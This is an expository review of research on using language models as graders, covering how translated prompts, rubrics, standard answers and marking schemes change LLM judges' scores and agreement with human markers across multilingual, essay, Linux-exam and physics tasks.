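In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested whether the best prompt for one model is also the best for another. They compared 9 prompting strategies on 4 open-weights judges in 27 languages, which produced 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5. The judges rated translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to maths problems. Most of these texts were human-written reference answers, which should receive high marks.

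Mehrabi and colleagues use the term monolingual prompting for a strategy in which the instructions, rubric and score descriptions are translated into the language of the text, although in the translation task the source text could still be in English. Compared with a plain prompt in English, this strategy raised the average score from Gemma 3 by 0.83. It lowered the average by 0.32 for Aya Expanse, 0.20 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.10 for Qwen2.5 72B.

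The detailed results don't support a simple rule that Gemma needs translated instructions and Aya needs English ones, although these averages suggest it. Gemma's scores were unusually low with the plain English prompt, averaging only 2.29 for the reference answers to questions, when scores on that task were generally above 4.5. With the other strategies, including those in English, its scores were in line with those of the other judges. The problem seems specific to that one English prompt, and translating it was only one of several ways to avoid the low scores.

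Aya's average is also misleading because four languages account for the entire decline. Its scores fell by 2.16 in Yoruba, 1.56 in Hausa, 1.20 in Swahili and 1.19 in Persian, while the average change across the other 15 languages in the comparison was zero.

The results also don't follow the pattern we would expect if models handle translated instructions badly because they were trained on too little text in the language. Scores should then fall most in the rarest languages, but Aya's scores hardly changed in Ewe, Twi or Wolof, and some of the largest falls for the Qwen models were in Spanish and French. This is weak evidence against the training-data explanation, because the tasks differed between languages and the Wolof figure comes from eight maths problems.

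The prompts also differed in more than language. Unlike the plain English version, the Catalan version that Mehrabi and colleagues print calls the judge an expert and leaves out the request to score each criterion before giving an overall mark. The paper lists only the French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian translations as checked by native speakers, so a poor translation could explain Aya's fall in Yoruba but probably not its fall in Persian.

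Where translated prompts lowered the scores, fluency scores fell the most, even though people had written most of the texts. So writing the instructions in the language of the answers doesn't reliably stop a judge from marking down the language itself, which was the problem with the German exam.

### Why a higher average is not a better grade

When nearly every text deserves a 5, even a judge that gives everything a 5 will have an almost perfect average. To find out whether translated instructions help a judge tell good work from bad, researchers need texts of varying quality that humans have rated.

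Outside English, Mehrabi and colleagues had human ratings only for machine translations into 11 African languages, about 12,600 in all. The table shows the rank correlation between each judge's scores and the human ratings.

| Judge | English instructions | Translated instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.406 | 0.455 | +0.049 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.326 | 0.219 | −0.107 |
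| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.398 | 0.414 | +0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.335 | 0.356 | +0.021 |

Three of the four judges did better with translated instructions, though two only slightly. The Qwen models improved here even though translated instructions had lowered the average scores they gave in the main experiment. The change in a model's average score therefore did not reliably show whether its judgement had improved.

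The English prompt in this table adds instructions to the plain one used for the figure of 0.83: the judge should apply the same criteria as it would to English content and not penalise a text for being in another language. The rise of 0.83 in Gemma's average and the rise of 0.049 in its correlation therefore measure the effects of different changes, and the second is the fairer test of translation.

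Another English prompt described the judge as a professional translator specialising in the relevant language pair. With this prompt, the correlations were 0.423 for Gemma, 0.404 for Aya, and 0.415 and 0.366 for the Qwen models. All four are higher than the English figures in the table, and all but Gemma's are higher than the translated figures. For the Qwen models, rewording the English instructions made at least as much difference as translating them. Anyone who compares just one English prompt with one translated prompt can therefore easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language.

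Aya's decline may also look worse than it would be in a classroom, because each correlation seems to combine all 11 languages. If translated instructions lowered every Yoruba score by two marks and left the Ewe scores unchanged, good Yoruba translations would rank below mediocre Ewe ones. The combined correlation would then fall, even if the judge still ranked the Yoruba translations correctly among themselves. A teacher who marks only in Yoruba would still get the right ranking, but the marks would be far too low.

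Mehrabi and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each choice could account for:

| Source of variation | All tasks | Summaries | Questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Prompting strategy | 1.2% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Interaction of judge and strategy | 5.6% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% |

A new prompt that raises every judge's scores by the same amount counts as an effect of strategy, while one that raises one judge's scores and lowers another's counts mostly as interaction. The interaction is larger than the effect of strategy on every task in the table, so a prompt that works well with one model may not work well with another.

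These shares measure how much scores varied, not how accurate they were, and they cover all nine strategies, most of which had nothing to do with language. Gemma's odd results with one prompt presumably increased the shares for judge and interaction. But the correlations with human ratings, which do not involve that prompt, also moved in different directions for different judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that most relied on a single judge model, so a recommendation for or against English may apply only to the model the researchers used.

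### Equal answers in different languages

A school that examines students in several languages also needs to give equally good answers equal marks, whatever their language. Using English instructions for everyone doesn't ensure this.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models grade the same answers in different languages, 25 in all. The instructions were always in English and named the language of the answer. They treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa. They report an average of about 0.3, which suggests that the models were very inconsistent across languages, but the figures they print are lower, averaging 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5. Agreement was worst in languages with little training data, such as Telugu.

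There is a serious objection to reading these figures as a measure of inconsistency. All the answers were correct reference answers, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them. Fleiss' kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

When a judge accepts almost everything, chance agreement is already close to 1, and a handful of differing verdicts is enough to bring kappa close to 0. Mehrabi and colleagues saw this happen in their own data. The accuracy and kappa that Fu and Liu report make it possible to work out how often two languages received the same verdict:

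| Model and task | Answers accepted | Agreement by chance | Actual agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 54.8% | 79.3% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3, translations | 53.6% | 50.3% | 57.5% | 0.15 |

GPT-4o has the highest kappa of the three, but GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in different languages far more often. The objection doesn't refute the whole finding, though, because Llama 3.3 accepted only about half of the correct translations, and its verdicts in two languages agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Its kappa is nearly the same as GPT-3.5's, so kappa alone reveals little about how often a model gives the same verdict in different languages.

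Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by pairing each multiple-choice question with one right answer and one wrong one. Across 23 languages, kappa was 0.95 for GPT-6.1, 0.81 for Jev and 0.63 for Qwen3.8-27B. The models were newer and the task was different, so we can't attribute the improvement over 2025 to the better design alone. But the results show that a current model can judge factual answers almost identically in many languages.

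Weaker models still treated some languages differently. Jev gave the same verdict as in English for 96.8% of answers in Albanian but only 77.5% in Yoruba. In languages with little training data, it mostly erred by accepting answers that it had correctly rejected in English, which in an exam would favour students who wrote in those languages. Qwen more often rejected correct answers, which would penalise those students.

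Essay marking, unlike multiple-choice marking, often requires judgements about qualities such as coherence. Chung and Freienthal argue that these judgements transfer badly between languages. They had six models write customer-service dialogues to the same specifications in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, and GPT-5 mini scored the dialogues. The models ranked similarly on grammar in all three languages, but their coherence rankings appeared unrelated, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian.

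The average coherence scores in the same paper don't fit those correlations. In every language, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are at the top, within 0.02 of each other, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and then Mixtral. Apart from the order of the top two, the ranking changes only in Hungarian, where the bottom two models swap places. Rankings based on these averages would have correlations above 0.8. Chung and Freienthal do not explain the difference, and until someone does, their result is weak evidence that judgements of coherence break down from one language to the next.

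## What a rubric in the prompt changes

Adding a rubric to the prompt seems to improve grades mainly when the model could not have guessed much of the rubric's content. In a Linux exam with its own scheme of deductions, a rubric made four recent models clearly more accurate. In ordinary essay marking, it mostly changed how severe the marks were, sometimes for the worse.

### Kinds of rubric and how they could affect a grade

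Teachers use the word "rubric" for several kinds of text, which give a model different information.

| Kind | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| List of criteria | Mark the essay for organisation, vocabulary and grammar. | Which qualities count |
| Level descriptions | 3: a clear argument with thin evidence and some errors | How good the work must be for each mark |
| Marking scheme | One mark for mentioning evaporation, one for saying that wind removes damp air | Which elements earn marks, and how many |

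A holistic rubric produces one mark for the whole answer, while an analytic rubric produces a separate mark for each trait, such as organisation or grammar. Either type can include level descriptions.

A rubric could change a grade by listing what earns marks. Without the rubric for the question about wet clothes, a model might give full marks to an answer that mentions only wind.

A rubric could also set how strictly the model grades. A request for a mark from 0 to 5 doesn't specify how good the work must be to earn a 3, and level descriptions are meant to define this.

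Finally, a rubric can split one judgement into several. Deciding whether an answer mentions evaporation, for example, is easier than deciding what grade the whole answer deserves. But each small decision can be wrong, and any errors affect the total.

### Whether a capable model needs a rubric

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) makes the strongest case that a rubric matters. It describes a system that turns exams into benchmarks for AI models, with LLM judges marking the answers. Given a rubric, small, cheap judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without a rubric, scores rose, the judges disagreed more, and the amount of reasoning they did began to affect the scores. On this view, a rubric records the exam writer's judgement, and a grader without one has to work out the answer itself.

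The argument against including a rubric is that a model's training data already contains many essays, marking guides and teachers' comments. A generic rubric that lists clear structure and few errors as criteria then adds length to the prompt but little information, and some models follow long prompts less reliably than short ones.

These positions are compatible if they apply to different tasks. In that benchmark, the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubrics' effect, and general knowledge of essay marking can't supply an official answer. A rubric should therefore help most when it contains facts or rules specific to the exam, and least when it restates criteria that most teachers share.

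### Agreement with human markers

In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) tested whether generic criteria are enough. Four models from 2024 marked all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11, a collection of exam essays by learners of English. One prompt contained the exam's 375-word rubric, another contained a 78-word summary of it, and a third only asked for a rating from 0 to 5. Experts had sorted the essays into high, medium and low, so Yoshida converted the models' scores into the same three bands.

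Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts significantly better with either a full or a summary rubric than with none. The full rubric raised QWK by less than 0.01 over the summary for Claude and Llama, and made no significant difference for GPT-4o mini. But Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed less with the experts as the rubric became more detailed. Yoshida reports a QWK of around 0.6, well below the 0.8 to 0.9 typical between experts.

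Both of Yoshida's rubrics describe every score level, so the result supports using short level descriptions but doesn't show that a bare list of criteria would work as well. The comparison with no rubric may also be slightly unfair, because the shared part of the prompt, as printed, instructs the model to use "the rubric below" even when there is none.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested the bare list. One of their prompts gave only the names of the traits and the scale, or just the scale where there was a single overall mark. The other added the full rubric text, with a description of each level. Five open-weights models, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS, marked three sets of essays:

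- ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays by US school students, each with one holistic mark from 1 to 6.
- ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by learners of English, with marks from 1 to 5 for six traits.
- DREsS has 8,487 essays, also by learners of English, with marks from 1 to 5 for three traits.

The full text raised QWK for all five models on ASAP 2.0, by 0.07 to 0.18, and lowered it for all five on DREsS, by 0.02 to 0.05. On ELLIPSE, two models did worse, two did better and one stayed the same. The largest change on ELLIPSE was a fall from 0.321 to 0.235 for Llama 3.1 70B, the best model overall.

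Kucia and colleagues conclude that full rubrics help with holistic marking and that short prompts usually work better for analytic marking. They suggest that long descriptions of several traits impose too many constraints at once. This is plausible, but the holistically marked essays also came from a different population and had a different scale and rubric. Marking the same essays both ways would be a better test.

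The clearest gains come from a more specialised exam. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 1,200 short answers in which second-year computer engineering students wrote Linux commands. Three instructors also marked every answer. The rubric listed acceptable alternative commands and common mistakes, with the deduction for each mistake. Each table cell gives the figure without the rubric and then with it. The instructors' mean grade was 5.41.

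| Model | Correlation with human marks | Average error per question | Mean final grade out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.811 → 0.867 | 0.165 → 0.124 | 4.73 → 5.05 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.829 → 0.888 | 0.144 → 0.100 | 4.98 → 5.39 |
| GLM 5 | 0.795 → 0.845 | 0.170 → 0.126 | 4.61 → 5.00 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.787 → 0.850 | 0.184 → 0.132 | 4.84 → 5.40 |

Every model improved on every measure when the prompt included a rubric, and each gain in correlation was larger than the gap between the best and worst models under either prompt. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rubric matters more than the choice of model, but they only compared prompts with and without a rubric and did not test rubrics of different quality.

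It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to the rubric itself. According to the paper's text, only the rubric prompt contained the correct answer, but the other prompt as printed contains it too. If the text is right, the experiment measured the combined effect of adding a rubric and the correct answer.

Even with the rubric, no model agreed with the instructors nearly as closely as the instructors agreed with each other, at a correlation of 0.949. One recurring error was penalising a student for using a filename that differed from the one in the sample solution, although the student had correctly created that file in an earlier question. A rubric for a single question cannot fix this, because the model also needs the student's earlier answer.

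A rubric doesn't always help, even with specialised content. On the computer-vision exam in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, removing the rubric breakdown from the prompt barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's average error, which went from 1.23 to 1.25 marks out of 35. Removing the separate marking guidelines raised it to 1.60, and removing the reference solution raised it to 1.63, though these two differences are uncertain because the comparison included only 100 students. The breakdown probably added little because the rest of the prompt already contained most of the same information.

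### Severity

The seemingly contradictory results from Kucia and colleagues make sense once we separate how severely a model marks from how well it ranks essays. They made 15 comparisons, testing two prompts with each of five models on three datasets. In 14 of them, QWK rose when the rubric moved the average mark closer to the human average and fell when the rubric moved it further away. In the other, QWK didn't change.

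Their figures for Llama 3.1 70B make it possible to check whether its ranking of the essays changed as well. Rearranging the earlier formula for QWK gives the ordinary correlation $r$ between the model's marks and the human ones:

$$r = \frac{\text{QWK}\,(s_h^2 + s_g^2 + b^2)}{2\,s_h\,s_g}$$

Here $s_h$ and $s_g$ are the standard deviations of the human and model marks, and $b$ is the mean shift. When the prompt gives only the trait names, QWK for cohesion in ELLIPSE is 0.566, the standard deviations are 0.66 and 0.56, and the mean shift is −0.12, so $r$ is 0.58. In the next table, values before the arrow are for the prompt with trait names only, and values after it are for the prompt with the full rubric.

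| Mark | QWK | Mean shift | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall | 0.533 → 0.601 | −0.39 → −0.05 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.566 → 0.412 | −0.12 → −0.55 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | 0.414 → 0.265 | −0.48 → −0.73 | 0.55 → 0.49 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.203 → 0.163 | −1.04 → −0.95 | 0.50 → 0.48 |
| DREsS, language | 0.458 → 0.414 | −0.50 → −0.62 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
| DREsS, content | 0.391 → 0.407 | +0.18 → +0.02 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

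The correlations hardly changed, with only syntax, one of ten marks across the three datasets, shifting by more than 0.04. These figures are approximate, because the published ones are rounded and average over two parts of each dataset. But they suggest that the full rubric made Llama neither much better nor much worse at telling strong essays from weak ones. The rubric changed how severe the marks were and how widely they were spread, which raised QWK on one dataset and lowered it on the others.

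On ASAP 2.0, the share of essays that received exactly the human mark also rose, from 17% to 47%. Part of this increase probably comes from the format of the marks rather than better judgement. With the shorter prompt, Llama missed the human mark on 83% of essays, so its average error would have been at least 0.83 if it had given only whole marks. The reported error is 0.73, which means it must have given some fractional marks, and these could never exactly match a whole human mark.

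On the Linux exam, however, the correlation rose by 0.05 to 0.06, which a uniform change in severity can't cause. The rubric seems to have helped the models recognise which answers deserved more credit and to have made their marks less harsh.

A rubric can make a model stricter or more lenient. On the Linux exam, it made all four models more lenient, although the prompts with and without it both asked for a rigorous examiner who penalises omissions. In Yoshida's experiment, a more detailed rubric also made Gemini 1.5 Flash more lenient, which moved its grades away from the experts' grades. On DREsS, all five models became stricter with a rubric, and the benchmark judges that marked without a rubric had been too generous.

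A constant error in severity is fairly easy to correct. Kucia and colleagues recommend marking a small set of essays by hand, measuring the model's mean shift and adjusting its other marks by that amount. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to detect a shift, but they are too few to measure it well. When the prompt gave only trait names, the model's errors in grammar marks had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so an estimate from five essays would typically be off by nearly 0.3 of a mark.

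### Consistency

None of the three main prompt comparisons reports repeated runs, so they don't show whether a rubric makes a model more likely to give the same answer the same mark twice. Most of the evidence on consistency is about agreement between different LLM judges.

The judges in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* agreed more when they had a rubric, though this alone doesn't make their marks more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure for clarifying a rubric's clauses without human marks. The clearer rubrics increased the judges' agreement with each other but not with humans. A clearer rule leads every judge to the same reading of the rubric, which may not be the one human markers would choose.

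*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 72B on marking short science answers, using a prompt that included the rubric and a reference answer. When the model labelled answers as correct or incorrect, it matched the human label 76% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. With five labels, including "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", accuracy fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34. Chance matches are rarer with more labels, but kappa already allows for this, so its drop means the finer distinctions were harder for the model.

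Deng and colleagues then ran each prompt ten times and kept only the labels on which enough runs agreed. At the strictest setting, which in effect required all ten runs to agree, the model labelled 54% of answers in the five-label task and got 64.1% of those right. It most often confused "correct" with "partially correct" and was generally too lenient. Every prompt included a rubric, so the experiment shows how well a model can apply one but not how much the rubric helped.

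### Splitting and elaborating the rubric

If a rubric helps by breaking the judgement into steps, making those steps explicit should help further. Wang, Ding and colleagues tested this in *AutoSCORE* (2026) on 6,656 answers by US school students. In their system, one call to the model finds the evidence for each part of the rubric and records it in a fixed format. A second call chooses the mark using this record, the answer and the rubric. The baseline was a single call with the same rubric.

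| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.150 → 0.261 | 0.533 → 0.504 |
| Biology | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.087 → 0.063 | 0.704 → 0.660 |
| English | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.354 → 0.447 | 0.422 → 0.490 |
| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.135 → 0.193 | 0.428 → 0.575 |

The figures show QWK with one call, then with two. Splitting the task helped all three models in English and on the essays, where the rubrics have four or five components. In biology, where marking is essentially counting key points, splitting made two of the three worse.

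In the paper's own illustration, the science rubric awards a 3 for a valid conclusion with two improvements to the experiment. The student draws a conclusion and proposes stating both the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The first call records only the weight, and the second call gives a 2. A human marker might also reject the type of plastic as an improvement, but if it counts, the 2 is wrong because the second call relied on an incomplete record.

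RAND, a US research organisation, found less benefit from splitting. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods on four benchmarks, one of which consists of student work: 235 persuasive essays by students in grades 6 to 12. The other three contain the output of AI models. All five methods start from a rubric:

- The single-rubric method gives the model the original rubric in one call.
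- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- Criteria decomposition turns the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- The list-of-items method asks for a separate yes-or-no decision on each item and adds up the results.
- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to search for better instructions.

The next table shows the average error on the student essays as a share of the scale. The researchers did not use the list-of-items method there.

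| Model | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Decomposition | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.180 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.167 | 0.300 |

Decomposition was worse than the single rubric for every model, though only barely for GPT-4.1. The cause may be the weights given to the subcriteria rather than the splitting itself. The researchers chose the weights using 85 essays written by a model, which seem to have been a poor guide to student writing. GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on the synthetic essays and 0.142 on the student essays.

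The report's headline result is that the single-rubric method cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baseline graders also used a single rubric but ran on weaker models, so the figure measures the benefit of a better model rather than the benefit of using a rubric.

Splitting did look useful for some weaker models. On a set of biology answers written by an AI model, the list-of-items method reduced the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.263 to 0.155. It slightly increased the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but the differences were well within the margin of error. These results fit only loosely with those of AutoSCORE, where the two-call method also helped GPT-4o on all four tasks.

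Letting a model expand the rubric is riskier. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, adding short examples to each criterion raised agreement between LLM judges and humans by 3–4% on yes-or-no verdicts. Agreement fell by 15–20% when an LLM expanded the criteria. A model's additions can include requirements that the rubric's author never intended, which the judge then applies.

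### Rubrics that models fail to apply

Including a rubric doesn't ensure that the model uses it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict an LLM judge's verdicts on health advice from four AI models. The classifier saw only the text of the criterion, not the advice, but its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50.

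This does not prove that the judge ignored the advice, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A teacher could also predict, without reading any scripts, that most of a class will miss a difficult point. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one response to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge passed the good response and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of pairs. It did the reverse in 17.8% and gave both responses the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each response would produce each of the first two outcomes 25% of the time, so the judge did only moderately better than chance.

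In another test, the researchers reversed the criterion and kept the response the same. The judge usually failed the response both times. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a response that mentions no dose fails both a criterion requiring the right dose and one requiring a wrong dose.

The judge in all these tests was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Bagaria and colleagues write that the problem is not due to limited model capacity, but they tested no larger judge. The results are a good reason to check whether a small model responds to the rubric, but they are weak evidence of how a leading model would behave.

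Larger models can also fail to follow a specific rule. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 answers in standard English, 20 each for mathematics, programming and essay questions. They then wrote three other versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The prompt described the score levels from 1 to 10 and forbade penalties for grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English.

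| Change to the essays | Marks lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Marks lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Marks in mathematics and programming hardly changed. The only significant loss was 0.40, for non-native phrasing in mathematics with Qwen. The difference from essays makes sense, because the quality of an argument is harder to separate from its wording than the correctness of an equation. For the same reason, the arguments in some of the informal essays may really have been weaker, although the researchers intended to preserve the content.

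Jadhav and colleagues did not run the prompt without the instructions to ignore style, so their experiment shows that the instructions were not enough, but not whether they had any effect. A school that wants to mark content alone can't rely on a line in the rubric, especially if many of its students write in a second language.

### When a rubric is worth including

A rubric is most likely to help when it contains grading decisions that a model could not infer from the question. The Linux rubric specified how many marks to deduct for a particular mistake, and the environmental chemistry rubric in the Arabic experiment divided the marks in a way that was not evident from the question.

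For general qualities of writing, a short description of each level is a sensible default. In Yoshida's experiment, the 78-word rubric lengthened the prompt by about a quarter, while the full one roughly doubled it for almost no gain. But even a short rubric can make a particular model's grading worse, and a full rubric may not help leading models at all, as Corsi and colleagues found with undergraduate psychology assignments.

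It is hard to say whether models from 2026 need rubrics less than those from 2024, because none of these studies gave an older and a newer model the same student work with and without a rubric. The 2024 models in Yoshida's experiment mostly benefited from a rubric, while Claude Opus 4.6 benefited on the Linux exam but not on the psychology assignments. The task therefore matters at least as much as the age of the model. Better models will probably need less help with common criteria, but a lecturer will still have to specify how many marks to deduct for a missing option in a command.

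## What standard answers and graded examples add

Grading prompts often add a rubric together with other aids, so readers can't tell from the grades alone which addition helped. The Linux exam prompt of Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues, for example, may have included the correct answer as well as a rubric. A standard answer supplies the facts, a marking scheme sets how many marks they earn, and graded examples show how strictly a marker applies the scheme to real answers.

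### How each aid can fail on its own

Take the question about why wet clothes dry faster on a windy day, and suppose a student writes:

The air next to the shirt soon fills with vapour and can hardly take any more. A breeze keeps replacing it with fresh air, so the shirt dries faster.

This deserves all three marks, although it never uses the words "evaporate", "wind" or "damp".

A grader with only the standard answer might look for its words and give a 2 because "evaporates" is missing. The standard answer contains the right physics, but it doesn't show which other wordings are acceptable or how many points to deduct for an omission.

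If the grader has only a marking scheme that awards one mark for each correct step, up to three, it has to work out the steps itself. It might count two steps because the answer has two sentences. The rubric in the original prompt avoids this problem by naming the steps. Most real marking schemes also name them, so they supply some of the facts needed to judge an answer as well as the rule for awarding marks.

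A grader that sees only graded examples may match the new answer to them on superficial features. If every example that earned a 3 uses "evaporate", and "the breeze blows the wet off" earned a 1, the grader might give the new answer a low mark because it sounds equally informal.

### What a standard answer changes

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues measured the effect of giving models a standard answer without a marking scheme. In this part of the study, five leading models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. A majority vote of three people determined the correct marks.

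The models marked the answers without a reference solution, with the official solution, and with a false solution containing a deliberate error, such as a wrong sign or a number ten times too large. The table shows the average marking error as a share of the available marks.

| Model | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
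| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Giving the models the correct solution reduced error and raised rank correlation with the human marks for every model. The solution therefore helped them tell good answers from bad ones, rather than only changing how severely they graded.

Every model graded much worse with the false solution than with no solution. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that human markers had given full marks. This was partly because the prompt told the models to compare each answer with the solution and be strict. Even so, a typing error in an answer key could lower a whole class's marks.

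Giving models a correct solution reduces some grading errors more than others. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that human graders had marked as worthless, usually because a wrong number looked plausible. That fell to two when the models had the solution. However, the number of fully correct answers that all five models gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In one such case, the student's answer was 9.361 yards and the textbook's was 9.4. These counts are too small to show that solutions make models reject more correct answers, but they suggest that a solution helps little when the difficulty is unfamiliar wording or rounding.

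*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found the same weakness in LLM judges of question answering. Judges that had only reference answers gave low scores to correct answers that the references left out. Averaging several judges' scores does not help, because they all make the same mistake.

A standard answer can also change how harshly a model grades. On the computer-vision exam in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Gemini Flash-Lite marked students 1.78 marks too low out of 35 with the reference solution and 3.30 marks too high without it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B graded far too harshly with the solution, possibly because it penalised any code that differed from it. Its average error was 7.49 marks, and removing the solution reduced that by 3.12 marks. But on a second exam, in machine learning, removing the solution barely changed Qwen's error.

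### Adding a marking scheme to the standard answer

An early test with GPT-4 suggested that a model grades too generously when given only a standard answer. In *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science*, Impey, Wenger and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade 120 answers from three online astronomy courses, ten for each of 12 questions. Its grades differed significantly from the instructor's when the prompt contained only the instructor's example answer (p < 0.001), but not when the prompt also contained a rubric, whether written by the instructor or by GPT-4.

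According to the paper's question averages, the instructor awarded 73% of the available marks across all 120 answers. GPT-4 awarded 82% with the example answer alone, 76% with the instructor's rubric added and 77% with its own rubric. Adding the instructor's rubric therefore removed about two-thirds of GPT-4's excess over the instructor's marks. The remaining gap was not significant, but that does not mean it was zero.

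Even with the instructor's rubric, GPT-4 and the instructor could give the same student quite different marks. The gap between their marks had a standard deviation of 15 to 22 percentage points, depending on the course. Impey and colleagues also report that the rubric reduced the typical difference from the instructor in all three courses, but they compared the average mark on each question, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

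*Large Language Models As MOOCs Graders* (Golchin, Garuda and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, prints GPT-4's replies to one student's answer about two planets outside the solar system. With only the standard answer to grade against, GPT-4 gave 9 out of 10. It deducted a mark because the student wrote that the "radial velocity" lasted 275 and 11 days, when these were orbital periods. It accepted the numbers, although the standard answer gives about 200 and 6 days. Adding the rubric raised the grade to 10 out of 10, because the rubric has no mark for reading the periods correctly.

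Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Grade Like a Human*, compared a coarse marking guide, which contained only the standard answer, with a fine one that also contained grading criteria. They used an OpenAI model to mark 40 students' answers to each of six questions from an operating-systems course. The fine guide reduced the average error on four questions, made no difference on one and increased it on one. The correlation with human marks rose on five of the six questions, with the largest increase on the first, from 0.46 to 0.74.

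On six simpler computer-science questions from an older dataset, the fine guide usually made grading worse. The average error rose on five of the six, and on one of those five the correlation with human marks fell from 0.69 to 0.03. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model already knows enough to mark easy questions and that detailed criteria only constrain it.

Another possible explanation is that a marking scheme helps mainly when it is the one the human markers used. Teaching assistants wrote the operating-systems criteria and followed them when marking. The older dataset had no criteria, so an LLM generated some, which the human markers never saw.

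Evidence from mathematics supports this explanation. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had LLM judges score AI-written competition proofs from 0 to 7. Experts had also scored the proofs. The judges received a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. Each cell gives the average error, followed by the mean shift in brackets.

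| Judge | Neither | Solution | Scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
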